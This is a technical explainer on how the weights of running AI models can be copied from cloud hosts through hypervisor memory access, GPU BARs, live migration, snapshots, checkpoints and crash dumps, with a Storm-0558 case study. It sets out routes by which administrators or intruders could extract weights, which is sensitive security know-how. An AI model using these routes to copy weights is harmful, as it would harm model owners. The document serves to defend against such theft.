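# Live migration, snapshots and hypervisor access to the weights of running AI models

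## Where a running model's weights sit and who can read them

The weights of a neural network are the numbers it learns in training. A complete copy of them, with a little code, is enough to run the model anywhere. A company that runs its model on rented servers has to put the weights on someone else's machines. The organisation that runs those machines is the operator. Each physical server, together with its privileged software, is a host. The hypervisor is the part of that software that creates virtual machines and assigns them memory, processors and devices. The customer works inside one of these virtual machines, called the guest.

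Operators have ordinary reasons to read or copy a guest's memory. They move running guests to other servers before repairs (live migration), save a guest's state to resume it later (a snapshot), write memory to a file after a failure so engineers can find the cause (a crash dump), and inspect live guests for malware (memory introspection). Whether one of these operations captures a model's weights depends on where they are at that moment and in what form.

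### From the disk to the GPU

A model at rest is a set of files. *FlashBoot* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to load large models quickly, reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters (individual weights), takes up 805 GB on disk. An owner who wants to keep a model secret encrypts the files, but how well this protects them depends on who holds the key. If the operator's storage service holds it, the service decrypts each block before the guest receives it, and the operator can do the same at any other time. If only the guest holds the key, the disk contains only ciphertext. But the key is then in the guest's memory, and a hypervisor that can read that memory can copy the key and decrypt the files at any time.

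To load the model, the guest's operating system decrypts the files into its page cache, the part of main memory where it keeps file contents that programs have recently read. *UMLoad* (2026) traces the steps on machines whose CPU and GPU share one memory, and the order is much the same on servers where the GPU has its own. The loading program first maps the weight file into its address space. When it accesses part of the mapped file, the operating system brings that part into the page cache. The program then allocates GPU memory and copies the weights into it, either straight from the mapped pages or through a staging buffer, an area of main memory used only for the transfer. The weights are plaintext from the page cache onwards. The loading program, the operating system and any administrator can read them inside the guest, and the hypervisor can read them from outside.

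This copy in main memory (called host memory below, although the guest uses it) can exist before the weights are transferred to the GPU and remain afterward. In *DeepServe* (2025), a system for serving language models, the cluster manager predicts which models will soon need more capacity and loads their weights into the page cache in advance. After the transfer to the GPU, the cached pages remain until the operating system needs the space. *The Ingestion Tax* (2026) deals with models too large for the GPU's own memory, whose weights stay in host memory, in the page cache, while the GPU reads them over a fast link. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, copy a running model directly from the GPUs of one server to those of others in the same rack, in about a third of a second, so the receiving servers need no copy of the weights in host memory.

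The weights are usually loaded into HBM (high-bandwidth memory), which sits in the same package as the GPU's processor. Here too they are plaintext. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of NVIDIA's GPUs, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) point out that code and data must be unencrypted in GPU memory for the GPU to work on them. The bytes in HBM differ somewhat from those in the file, because the loader rearranges the weights into the layout that the GPU's routines expect and duplicates some of them on every GPU. As a result, DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes 217 GB on each of four GPUs, or 868 GB in all. Someone who stole an image of HBM would have to work out that layout, but the weights would not be encrypted.

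### How the host reads a guest's memory

The processor translates a program's virtual addresses into physical addresses using page tables that the operating system maintains. In a virtual machine, the guest operating system's page tables contain "physical" addresses that aren't real locations in the server's memory. The hypervisor maintains a second level of tables that maps these addresses to real locations. Intel calls this hardware feature EPT, and AMD calls it NPT.

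Second-level tables prevent a guest from touching memory that the hypervisor has not assigned to it, but they don't restrict the host. *The x86 kvm shadow mmu*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that under KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, a guest's memory is part of the address space of a process on the host. That process can read the guest's memory much as it reads its own variables, and the host's kernel can read the process's memory. Neither needs to exploit a flaw, because KVM allows this access by design. The same document lists among KVM's requirements that Linux be able to swap guest memory out, move its pages and, for live migration, track which pages the guest has changed.

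Disk controllers, network cards and GPUs can use direct memory access (DMA) to read and write host memory without the CPU handling each byte. NVIDIA's *Developing a Linux Kernel Module using GPUDirect RDMA* describes the usual sequence. A program requests a transfer for a range of virtual addresses, the kernel translates the range into physical pages and pins them so they can't be moved, and the driver programs the device's DMA engine with the list of pages.

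A device that could address all memory could read the memory of every guest on the server. Modern servers therefore have an IOMMU, which applies page tables to devices as the processor does to programs. *VFIO*, the Linux kernel's documentation of its framework for assigning devices to guests, describes how the IOMMU confines an assigned device to the memory that host software has mapped for it. On an ordinary server, however, host software also fills in the IOMMU's tables, so it can map a guest's pages for one of its own devices. The IOMMU protects guests from one another's devices but does not restrict the host's access to guest memory.

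### How the host reads GPU memory

Copying all of a guest's host memory does not copy HBM, which is on the GPU. In GPU passthrough, a common arrangement, the operator gives a whole physical GPU to one guest, and the guest's own driver runs it. The host can still access the GPU over PCIe, the bus between CPU and GPU. A PCIe device presents windows in the server's physical address space, called BARs after the base address registers that set their position. Reading an address inside a window returns the contents of the device. NVIDIA's GPUs have several BARs, some of which can map arbitrary GPU memory. According to a copy of the product brief at Manuals.plus, one BAR on the H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, spans 128 GiB, which is enough to cover all 80 GB of HBM. Gu and colleagues write that, unless the GPU is in a confidential mode, administrators on the host can freely read and modify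 its control registers and memory through the BARs.

This access is even more obvious on newer machines. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper connects a CPU and a GPU with a coherent link that lets each use the other's memory directly. Once the server has booted, the PCIe window is no longer used for GPU memory, which instead appears on the host as one contiguous physical region. A host process can map this region and use it like regular RAM, as Agrawal (2024) notes in *vfio/nvgrace-gpu*, a set of changes to the Linux kernel. The later GB200 and GB300 have the same memory architecture, according to Curtin (2026), in *[PATCH] vfio/nvgrace-gpu*.

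What an operation captures depends on which memory it reads, so protecting only host memory or only HBM leaves the other exposed. A tool that saves only host memory misses weights that exist solely in HBM, but it captures the disk key and whatever remains in the page cache and staging buffers. A tool that reads HBM gets the weights in use, even if the guest has cleared its page cache.

### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

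Encryption at rest protects stored files, and encryption in transit protects data on a network, typically with TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article on AMD's technology, notes that neither protects data while a program is processing it. Protection for data in use has to come from the hardware that processes it, and for a model on a GPU, that protection has three parts.

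A confidential VM is a guest whose memory the processor encrypts and isolates from the host. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and Intel's is TDX, for which Intel calls the guest a trust domain. Under SEV-SNP, each guest gets its own random key at boot, and an engine in the memory controller uses the key to encrypt the guest's private data on its way to the memory chips and decrypt it on the way back. The hypervisor still schedules the guest, allocates its memory and controls the second-level page tables, but it gets only ciphertext when it reads the guest's private pages. Another table, which software cannot edit directly, records the owner of every 4 KB page, and the processor blocks the host from writing to guest-owned pages. The guest marks some pages as shared so that it can communicate with ordinary devices. The host can read these pages, so the guest has to encrypt any secret before placing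 it there.

A confidential VM does not by itself protect HBM. Confidential GPU mode protects it by blocking the host's access to a protected region of GPU memory and encrypting the traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM. The weights in HBM remain in plaintext, so only the access block keeps the host from reading them there. The mode also needs the confidential VM, because the weights pass through the guest on their way to the GPU and the guest's driver holds the keys for the transfer.

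Attestation lets the customer check that these protections are on. The check is necessary because, according to NVIDIA, the hypervisor host issues the commands that enable or disable the H100's confidential mode. For a confidential VM on AMD hardware, a small security processor on the CPU produces a report containing the firmware versions and a hash of the code and data with which the guest started, and signs it with a key unique to that chip. The guest can add a hash of its own public key to the report. The customer's key server verifies the signature, compares the hashes with those it expects, and only then sends the disk key, encrypted so that only this guest can decrypt it. The GPU also supplies a signed report. If the customer's server requires both reports, the weights are first decrypted inside a machine that the customer has checked.

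### How much of a model one host holds

The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, occupy 140 GB. Two 80 GB GPUs can hold them, with 20 GB left for working data. Both GPUs will normally sit in the same server, so whoever controls that host can reach the entire model. This can also be true of much larger models. Zhu and colleagues ran their 1.6-trillion-parameter model on four GPUs in a single server.

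Training takes far more memory. Adam, a widely used optimizer (the procedure that updates the weights), keeps two running averages for every parameter. Mixed-precision training does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers but also keeps a 32-bit "master" copy of the weights, so that small updates are not lost to rounding. *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (Mehta, 2026) adds up the bytes for a model of exactly this size, using the accounting from *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on splitting training state across GPUs.

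| Training state | Bytes per parameter | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 140 GB |
| Master weights, 32-bit | 4 | 280 GB |
| Adam's two averages, 32-bit | 8 | 560 GB |
| Total | 16 | 1,120 GB |

A thief needs only the data in the first row or the third. The total of about 1.1 TB would exactly fill fourteen 80 GB GPUs, leaving no room for activations, the intermediate results of the computation. A server commonly has eight such GPUs, so the job needs at least two servers. If the software divides everything evenly over 32 GPUs in four servers, each server holds 280 GB, a quarter of every row.

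The figure of 16 bytes per parameter is a convention, and *FlashOptim* (Gonzalez Ortiz, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cuts it to 7 by storing the optimizer's numbers more compactly. At 7 bytes, the same training state comes to 490 GB, which could fit in one eight-GPU server. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report from NVIDIA, discusses DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model whose 685 billion parameters would need about 11 TB at 16 bytes each. This mixture-of-experts model divides much of its network into many parallel "experts" and uses only a few for each piece of text. All the experts must still be in memory during training, and they span several servers. Offloading part of the training state to host memory reduces the GPU memory needed, but an ordinary hypervisor can read host memory.

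A host that holds only a quarter of the training state may still be able to read the whole model, depending on how training is split across GPUs. In plain data parallelism, every GPU keeps a full copy of the weights and works on different data, so the method works only for models that fit on one GPU. Fully sharded training (ZeRO Stage 3 or FSDP) stores only a fraction of the weights on each GPU, but before computing each layer, every GPU gathers that layer's complete weights from the others, then discards them after use. A host that read HBM at the right moments could in principle collect every layer in a single training step. Tensor and pipeline parallelism divide the computation itself and have no such gathering step, so a host can read only the portion that its own GPUs work on. To get the whole model, an intruder would then have to control several hosts or find where the training program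 writes its checkpoints, the saved weights and optimizer state from which a run can resume.

### The adversaries

The most powerful adversary is a malicious administrator, an employee of the operator with legitimate control of the host. According to Gu and colleagues, designers of confidential computing assume this person can replace the boot firmware, the host's operating system and the hypervisor, read host memory, watch and alter traffic between CPU and GPU, load different firmware onto the GPU, or remove it from the server. The designers do not try to protect against a host that refuses to run the guest, or against someone who opens the chip package to probe the HBM inside. Confidential computing also does not help if the attacker breaks into the guest itself, where the weights are plaintext by design.

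An intruder who controls the host has much the same powers as the operator, except physical access. In this case the operator is honest and may not know about the intrusion. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, stresses that distrusting the host does not imply that anyone there means harm. Host software is large and offers many points of attack, so customers benefit from having to trust less of it.

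The remaining adversary steals a copy of a guest's memory, such as a snapshot or crash dump, that an honest operator made as a matter of routine. The thief can take the file from wherever it is stored, possibly long after the guest has shut down, and needs only read access to it, with no access to the host or skill with hypervisors. Short retention periods and encrypted backups help against this thief but do little against an administrator who holds the backup keys.

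## Live migration and snapshots of an ordinary GPU virtual machine

To live-migrate a guest, the operator's software copies its memory to another server while the guest keeps running, then switches over to the copy. Most hypervisors do this with a method called pre-copy. Clark, Fraser and colleagues (2005) built an influential version for the Xen hypervisor, described in *Live Migration of Virtual Machines*. They pointed out that customers can run whatever they like without giving the operator a login, and the operator can move a guest without knowing what is in it. An operator can therefore copy a model's weights to a second server without knowing that the guest runs a model.

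### Pre-copy step by step

1. The source host asks the destination host to reserve an empty virtual machine of the right size.
2. The source hypervisor sends all of the guest's memory while the guest keeps running, and tracks which pages the guest changes. One way to track them is to remove write permission from every page beforehand. The first write to a page then interrupts the guest for a moment, and the hypervisor marks the page as changed and restores the permission.
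3. The hypervisor sends the changed pages again, then the pages that changed during that second round, and so on.
4. When little remains, or when further rounds stop helping, the hypervisor pauses the guest. It sends the last changed pages and the state of the virtual processors.
5. The destination confirms that it has everything and starts the guest. The source may now discard its copy.

Just before the last step, both hosts hold a complete copy of the paused guest. Clark and colleagues designed it this way so that the source can resume its copy if the migration fails.

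The length of the pause depends on the size of the guest's memory (M), the network bandwidth (B) and the rate at which the guest changes its memory (D). Round 0 sends everything and takes M/B seconds. In that time the guest changes D × M/B of its memory, so round 1 has to send M(D/B). The same reasoning applies to every later round, so round i sends

M(D/B)^i

and takes (M/B)(D/B)^i seconds. The rounds shrink only if D is below B.

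Suppose a guest has 160 GB of memory and changes 1.25 GB of it every second, and a 100-gigabit link copies 12.5 GB per second. The ratio of the change rate to the link speed, D/B, is then 0.1, so each round of copying transfers a tenth as much data as the one before.

| Round | Data sent | Time taken | Memory changed meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 160 GB | 12.8 s | 16 GB |
| 1 | 16 GB | 1.28 s | 1.6 GB |
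| 2 | 1.6 GB | 0.128 s | 0.16 GB |
| Pause | 0.16 GB | 0.013 s | none |

The migration sends about 178 GB in 14.2 seconds, but the guest stops for only 13 milliseconds. If the hypervisor paused the guest before copying anything, the pause would last 12.8 seconds.

At the other extreme, a guest that changes 12.5 GB or more of fresh memory every second leaves as much to send after each round as before it. Clark and colleagues conclude that the early copying is then wasted and the hypervisor should pause the guest at once. Most guests fall in between. They write constantly to a set of pages, which Clark and colleagues call the writable working set. These pages change again in every round, however short, so the formula underestimates the pause. If the working set is 2 GB, the pause on this link can't fall below 0.16 seconds. Even so, in their experiments the pause was 60 milliseconds for a Quake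 3 game server and 210 milliseconds for a web server under a standard benchmark.

Google uses much the same procedure today. Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events* calls the rounds of copying the "source brownout" and the pause the "blackout", which typically lasts much less than a second. During the "target brownout" that follows, the guest runs on the new host while the old host still forwards its network traffic.

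### Weights that stay the same and weights that change

An inference server constantly reads its weights but doesn't need to write to them. Suppose 140 GB of the 160 GB in the example are the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model. The hypervisor sends all of them in round 0 and doesn't need to resend them. All 16 GB left for round 1 comes from the other 20 GB, which includes the working data for requests in progress.

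So after 12.8 seconds the destination has the complete model, although the guest is still running on the source. If the operator cancels at that point, or the destination fails to start the guest, the customer may notice nothing, but the destination still has the weights. How long they stay there depends on how that host clears its memory. Linux normally wipes memory when it gives it to a new process, not when the old process releases it, so the weights can remain in unused memory. They can also remain on the source after a successful migration.

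Another method, post-copy, starts the guest on the destination first and fetches each page over the network when the guest needs it. It sends each page only once, but if either host fails partway through, neither has a complete guest. *Seamless Transitions* (Attar-Khorasani, Sherpa and colleagues, 2025), a review of migration methods, reports that almost no real-world system uses post-copy for this reason. It would also suit a language model badly, because a dense model (one that uses all its weights for every piece of text) would have to pull 140 GB across the network before producing its first word on the new host. That transfer would take 11.2 seconds on the link above. The destination would then have all the weights, as with pre-copy.

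Training is harder to copy because every step rewrites the weights. In the earlier example, a 70-billion-parameter training run is spread evenly over four servers, each holding 280 GB of training state, and one step changes nearly all of it. The link needs 22.4 seconds to send 280 GB. If a step takes 10 seconds, the guest changes about 28 GB per second, more than twice what the link can carry, so nearly all the state has changed again by the end of each copying round. To get a consistent copy, the hypervisor has to pause the guest for the full 22.4 seconds. The other three servers would have to wait too, since each step needs results from all four.

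A thief may not need a consistent copy. Copying the memory once without pausing the machine would yield a mixture of weights from a few consecutive training steps. A single step usually changes the weights very little, so the mixture would probably work about as well as any one version. It couldn't be used to resume the run exactly, but it could still answer questions. A tool that could locate the 16-bit weights could also copy only those and skip the optimizer state. Each server's share of these weights is 35 GB, which takes 2.8 seconds to send, well within one step.

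### What encrypting the migration traffic protects

Operators can encrypt the data that passes between the two hosts, usually with TLS. Migration software on the source host reads the guest's memory in plaintext, encrypts it and sends it to the destination host, where the software decrypts it and writes it into the new guest's memory. Someone who taps the cable between the hosts gets only ciphertext. Both hosts have the session keys, though, and can read the guest's memory even without them.

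Authentication has a similar limit. Google's hosts authenticate the connection before a migration begins, which stops an outsider's machine from posing as the destination but doesn't help if an intruder already controls a genuine destination server. If the intruder could also give orders to the software that manages the cluster, they could have guests sent to that server one after another. Migrating a confidential VM safely requires that neither host's ordinary software ever hold the keys.

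### vGPU and passthrough

The steps above copy only host memory. Whether a migration also copies HBM depends on how the operator connected the GPU to the guest.

With a vGPU, software on the host manages the physical GPU and presents a virtual one to the guest. This software tracks which GPU memory belongs to which guest, and can save the virtual GPU's state and load it on another machine. NVIDIA's *Live Migration* lists three platforms where guests with vGPUs can migrate: Red Hat Enterprise Linux with KVM, Ubuntu with KVM, and VMware vSphere. Red Hat's *Live migrating a virtual machine with an attached NVIDIA vGPU* adds that a guest with several vGPUs can also migrate. The two hosts need closely matching hardware. NVIDIA doesn't support migration between H100, H200 and H800 boards, for instance, or between the 80 GB and 94 GB versions of a board.

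A guest can continue computing after a live migration only if its GPU memory moves with it. The copy therefore has to contain everything in HBM, including the weights, and host software handles it on both the source and destination machines.

The GPU's memory also makes migration slower. VMware bases its published estimates of the pause for guests with vGPUs on a migration speed of 10 gigabits per second. At that speed, 80 GB of GPU memory takes 64 seconds to send. If the software can't send much of it before the pause, the model stops answering for about that long.

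With passthrough, where the guest's own driver runs the GPU, the hypervisor has no general way to stop the GPU's work, save its internal state and recreate it on another GPU. The hypervisor also has trouble tracking changes to the guest's host memory, because the GPU can write there by DMA, bypassing the page permissions that the hypervisor uses to detect CPU writes. NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* rules out live migration with passthrough. Broadcom, which owns VMware, tells administrators to shut down guests with passthrough GPUs manually before servicing the host, and recommends using vGPUs instead. According to Broadcom, even guests with vGPUs can't migrate if the program uses CUDA Unified Memory, which gives the CPU and GPU a shared address space.

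The hypervisor can't move a passthrough guest while keeping it running. This doesn't protect the weights, because an administrator doesn't need to move the guest to read HBM or host memory. Switching from passthrough to vGPU gives the operator a supported routine that exports the contents of HBM during everyday maintenance.

### What the large clouds do with GPU machines

Google Cloud can't live-migrate virtual machines with GPUs, so it stops them for host maintenance, typically once every two weeks. Most get 60 minutes' notice, but three of its newer types, A4X, A4 and A3 Ultra, get only 10 minutes. Google also doesn't live-migrate machines that use TPUs, its own AI chips, or RDMA, which lets network cards read and write the memory of other servers directly. Google Cloud says that migration would severely slow high-performance computing programs, and that it is better to restart them from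 a checkpoint.

Microsoft says that more than 90 percent of its customers' virtual machines on Azure, its cloud, are eligible for live migration. It excludes the N series, which have GPUs, and the H series, which are for high-performance computing. According to Microsoft's specifications, neither its machines with eight H200 GPUs nor its GB300 machines, which have four NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs each, support live migration or "memory preserving updates", in which the guest pauses on the same server while the operator updates the host.

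AWS is less clear about GPU machines. *How host maintenance works for Amazon EC2 Dedicated Hosts* describes two methods for moving guests off a failing server that a customer has rented whole: live migration, which preserves memory, and a reboot, which doesn't. The method depends on the type of machine, and AWS doesn't specify which one it uses for GPU machines. On its wider fleet, AWS can also schedule a reboot that either leaves the machine on the same host or moves it to a new one, according to *Manage Amazon EC2 instances scheduled for reboot*.

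AWS also makes the unusual promise that, on its Nitro servers, no person or system has any mechanism to log in to the host or access a guest's memory, and that administrators can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which reveals customer data. But AWS does live-migrate some guests with their memory intact, so some part of its own software must copy that memory. The promise is easiest to understand as a claim that no employee can obtain the memory that the software copies. If so, it protects customers against a malicious administrator for as long as the design works as AWS describes it, but they still have to trust AWS's software.

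Google Cloud and Azure rule out live migration for all their GPU machines, including the clusters that train and run the largest models. NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* covers its GB200 and GB300 racks, which each join 72 GPUs, only on bare metal, meaning servers that run without a hypervisor and so have no virtual machines to migrate. This is a limit on what NVIDIA's enterprise software supports. Azure evidently runs virtual machines on GB300 hardware, but it can't migrate them.

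This is most likely to change in private clusters. Large models usually run on HGX boards, which join eight GPUs in one server. An older release of NVIDIA's *Support Matrix* listed vGPU support for these boards only under VMware vSphere, and passthrough on other hypervisors. NVIDIA has since added vGPU configurations for the eight-GPU B300 board. An operator who chose them might be able to migrate large inference guests with up to eight GPUs' worth of HBM.

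The amount of memory alone would make such migrations slow. One of Azure's H200 machines has 1,850 GiB of host memory and about 1,130 GB of HBM. The first round of pre-copy would take more than four minutes at 12.5 GB per second. Stopping the guest and reloading the weights from storage is simpler.

Even if a customer has confirmed that its GPU servers never migrate, its other machines may. Weights often pass through guests that have no GPU, such as one that downloads and converts the model files, and a key server may hold the disk key. These guests can be live-migrated like any other. Azure live-migrates guests for planned maintenance, for hardware failures (including ones that its machine-learning models predict) and to fit them onto its servers more efficiently. Microsoft doesn't announce these migrations in its web portal, but a program inside the guest can query for them.

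### Suspended guests and memory snapshots

A hypervisor can also write a guest's memory to a file instead of sending it to another host. It pauses the guest, saves its memory and the state of its virtual processors and devices, and later loads them to resume the guest from that point. The operation is called a suspend if the guest stops once the file is complete, and a memory snapshot if the guest continues to run and the operator keeps the file as a point to return to.

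Under KVM, saving a guest uses the same code as migrating it, but writes to a file instead of a destination host. A GPU that blocks migration therefore normally blocks saving too, so an operator can't use the standard command to suspend a guest with a passthrough GPU. NVIDIA does support suspending and resuming guests with vGPUs, on every GPU that supports its vGPU software for computing, depending on the hypervisor and version. The saved state has to include the guest's GPU memory for its GPU work to resume, so suspending a guest that is running a model copies the weights from HBM into a file.

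Resuming the guest doesn't always work. NVIDIA warns, for example, that it fails if the new host runs an older main release of the vGPU software than the old host did. Someone who steals the file doesn't have to resume the guest. Unless the operator encrypts the file, it contains the weights as plain bytes, and the thief only needs to find them and work out their layout.

A snapshot that leaves out HBM can be nearly as damaging if it contains the guest's disk key. Someone who also has a copy of the encrypted disk can decrypt the model without access to the GPU. The snapshot and the disk copy can be from different times, as long as the disk key hasn't changed.

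By "snapshot", cloud companies usually mean a disk-only snapshot, which copies the blocks on a virtual disk but not host memory or HBM. Its secrecy, like that of the disk itself, depends on who holds the encryption key. If the operator's storage service holds it, anyone who can get that service to decrypt the snapshot obtains the weight files in a convenient form, with their names and layout intact.

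Even a disk-only snapshot can contain weights that the customer never meant to store, because programs inside the guest sometimes write memory to disk. The operating system may move little-used memory to a swap file, and a training program saves checkpoints. Encrypting the whole disk protects these copies, but encrypting only the original model files does not.

### GPU checkpoints

A GPU checkpoint captures a single process rather than a whole guest. CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore In Userspace) has been available for checkpointing ordinary Linux processes since 2012. As Attar-Khorasani and colleagues describe it, CRIU freezes the process, collects its details from the kernel, and injects code that writes out the process's memory. CRIU then removes the code, leaving no trace in the process. The memory normally goes into image files on disk, but during a migration CRIU can send it straight to a "page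 server" on the destination.

CRIU by itself can't save what is on the GPU. NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint, a small command-line tool that works through the GPU driver, moves that data to where CRIU can save it. It stops the process from submitting new work to the GPU, waits for existing work to finish, copies the process's GPU memory (HBM) into host memory, and releases the GPU. The process still exists, and CRIU can save the copied data along with the rest of it. To restore the process, the tools reverse these steps.

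*HETGPU* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes NVIDIA's checkpoint interface as experimental and notes that the program running on the GPU has to stop first. This is a small obstacle for inference, since each piece of GPU work usually finishes quickly. *SOMA* (Hasanov, Lin and Syed Ali, 2026), which compares ways of moving a running program, reports a stricter condition, that NVIDIA's restore works only on the same type of chip with enough memory. As with a suspended guest, this limits someone who wants to resume the process but not someone who wants the weights.

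These tools also put weights that were previously only in HBM into host memory, so after someone inside a passthrough guest runs cuda-checkpoint, a copy of host memory alone includes them. Running the tools requires administrative rights over the system that runs the GPU driver, which the customer has in a passthrough guest. In a container service, customers' programs share an operating system that the provider runs, so the provider has these rights and can checkpoint a customer's process without logging in to any of the customer's systems. These checkpoints aren't available in NVIDIA's confidential GPU mode.

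The main commercial reason for such checkpoints is to start models quickly. A new inference server spends much of its start-up time reading weights from storage, compiling code for the GPU and warming up. A provider can do this once, save the ready process, and start later copies from the snapshot. Modal, a company that rents GPUs in containers, offers GPU memory snapshots, which Hasanov and colleagues describe as experimental and tied to the type of machine that made them. Firecracker, a hypervisor for small virtual machines, offers similar snapshots for guests without GPUs. A start-up snapshot that includes GPU memory may contain the whole model, which for a 70-billion-parameter model means 140 GB of weights. The provider wants to keep this file close to its servers and read it as often as possible.

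Hasanov and colleagues built a system that avoids the hypervisor and the driver. It saves a Python program's variables, including a model's parameters and the optimizer's state, in a package they call a capsule. When the cloud company gives notice that it is about to reclaim a cheap "spot" machine, the program pauses and uploads its capsule to storage in the same cloud and region. The system looks for a new machine only after the upload. If the original machine has already gone, the system keeps the capsule until a new one is ready. The customer needs no special access from the operator to run the system, but it again leaves a copy of the weights on the operator's storage.

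### Who can read the copies and how long they last

| Operation | Captures HBM | Where the copy goes | When it normally ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live migration with vGPU | Yes | Memory of the destination host | When the guest stops or moves on |
| Suspend with vGPU | Yes | File on the operator's storage | After the guest resumes, if the software deletes it |
| Memory snapshot | Only if the hypervisor can save the GPU's state | File on the operator's storage | When someone deletes it |
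| cuda-checkpoint alone | Yes | Host memory of the same machine | When the process resumes or ends |
| cuda-checkpoint with CRIU | Yes | Image files, or memory of another server | When someone deletes them |
| Disk-only snapshot | No | The operator's snapshot storage | When someone deletes it |

Where the saved memory is stored depends on the software. VMware normally keeps a snapshot's memory in a .vmem file in the same folder as the guest's other files. libvirt, a common management tool for KVM, has two save commands. One saves to a file the administrator chooses, which stays until someone removes it. The other saves to a file in libvirt's own directory, which libvirt deletes when the guest starts again.

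On the host, only administrators can normally open these files. But the files are often on shared storage, where the storage system's administrators and any other host that mounts it can also read them. If a backup program copies the folder every night, the backup staff and anyone with access to the backup storage can read them too. VMware can encrypt a guest's files, including its saved memory, but the host needs the key to write them, so the operator's administrators can still read the contents.

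Most of these files have no expiry date unless the operator sets one. An administrator might take a memory snapshot before a risky update, confirm that the update worked, and forget the snapshot. Deleting the snapshot later doesn't delete backup copies of it. A provider that uses a snapshot to start new copies of a model quickly has to keep it for as long as it wants to start them, which may be months.

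The age of a copy matters less for weights than for most secrets. A customer can make a leaked password or disk key useless by replacing it, but a leaked copy of the weights keeps working and loses value only as better models appear.

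## Crash dumps and the stolen Microsoft signing key

Engineers often read crash dumps on machines that are less protected than the one that crashed, so someone has to send them the file. The best-known suspected leak by this route involves a cryptographic key at Microsoft.

### The Storm-0558 case

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese state. The group forged login tokens and signed them with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016 for consumer accounts. A flaw in Microsoft's checks made the tokens work for business and government accounts too. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021 but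 hadn't.

In September 2023, Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* offered an explanation of how the group got the key. The signing system, which ran in an isolated production network, crashed in April 2021 and left a dump of the crashed process. Microsoft's software should have removed any secrets from the dump, but a race condition (a bug that depends on the timing of events) let the key through. Staff then moved the dump to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which has internet access, and a scan for credentials did not detect the key. Later, Storm-0558 took over the account of an engineer who could reach that environment. Microsoft called this "the most probable mechanism" but had no logs showing the theft, because it hadn't kept them long enough.

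On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction to the same page, saying it had not found a crash dump containing the key. The race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key could be in it. Microsoft had also first described moving dumps out as standard practice, but now said only that its rules had not prohibited it. Its "leading hypothesis" was still that operational errors let key material leave the signing environment and that the group reached it in the debugging environment through the engineer's account, but this no longer depended on a crash dump.

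The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft realised soon after publishing its September account that it was wrong. Microsoft told the Board about the error in November 2023 but didn't correct the account until four months later, after repeated questions. It had drawn up 46 hypotheses about how the key was stolen, including that the attackers had a quantum computer. According to the Board, Microsoft came to consider the crash dump explanation no more probable than the others.

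According to the Board, the engineer had joined Microsoft when it bought Affirmed Networks in 2020. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then issued the engineer corporate credentials, and the group captured a login token and used it to enter the corporate network between April and August 2021. Microsoft has no direct evidence that this intrusion led to the one in 2023, but thinks it did, mainly because it knows of no other time the group got into its network.

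The group had the key in 2023 and had been inside Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, when Microsoft's rules let crash dumps leave the signing environment. Nobody has shown that a dump contained the key, or that the group took the key from the debugging environment. But Microsoft couldn't rule out theft through a crash dump, and the logs that might have shown whether it happened were gone by the time Microsoft looked.

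### Four kinds of dump

| Dump | What triggers it | Weights it can hold | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process dump | The operating system, when a program crashes | Copies in the program's host memory | A folder on the same machine, or wherever its administrator chooses |
| Guest kernel dump (kdump) | The guest's kernel, when it crashes | Copies in the page cache and in programs' memory, unless filtered out | A disk or server that the customer chooses |
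| Hypervisor's dump of a guest | An administrator of the host, at any time | Any copy in the guest's host memory | A file on the host, and sometimes a software vendor |
| GPU program dump | NVIDIA's driver, after a GPU error or on request | Everything the program keeps in HBM, unless filtered out | The program's working folder, or a path set in advance |

A process dump of an inference server can include staging buffers and any layers that the server keeps in host memory. By default, Linux leaves out unmodified pages mapped from a file, so a weight file that the program has mapped but not copied won't appear. Inside a virtual machine, the customer decides whether to allow these dumps and where to keep them, while in a container service the provider decides.

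Kdump handles crashes of the Linux kernel itself. It keeps a second, small kernel in reserved memory, which starts when the main kernel crashes and saves the contents of the main kernel's memory. On a rented machine, the customer sets this up. Red Hat's *Configuring kdump for Microsoft Azure instances* calls for administrator rights inside the guest, and the customer may have to adjust the amount of reserved memory and where the dump is saved. Some confidential VMs don't support kdump. An operator can also trigger a guest's dump from outside. On Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor, an administrator can send the guest an interrupt that makes it crash and write its own dump, according to Microsoft. The guest then saves the file to the location the customer has configured.

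A hypervisor can dump a guest's memory without the guest's cooperation. Red Hat's *Creating a Dump File of a Guest Virtual Machine's Core* describes the KVM command, `virsh dump`, which can leave the guest running while the host copies its memory. Its memory-only mode works even on guests that can't migrate because they have a passthrough GPU. The resulting file contains the guest's RAM, including any disk key held there, but not the passthrough GPU's HBM. Red Hat requires this mode for dumps that customers attach to support cases, so a copy of a guest's memory can end up at a third company. Microsoft also has a tool that converts existing Hyper-V snapshots into full memory dumps.

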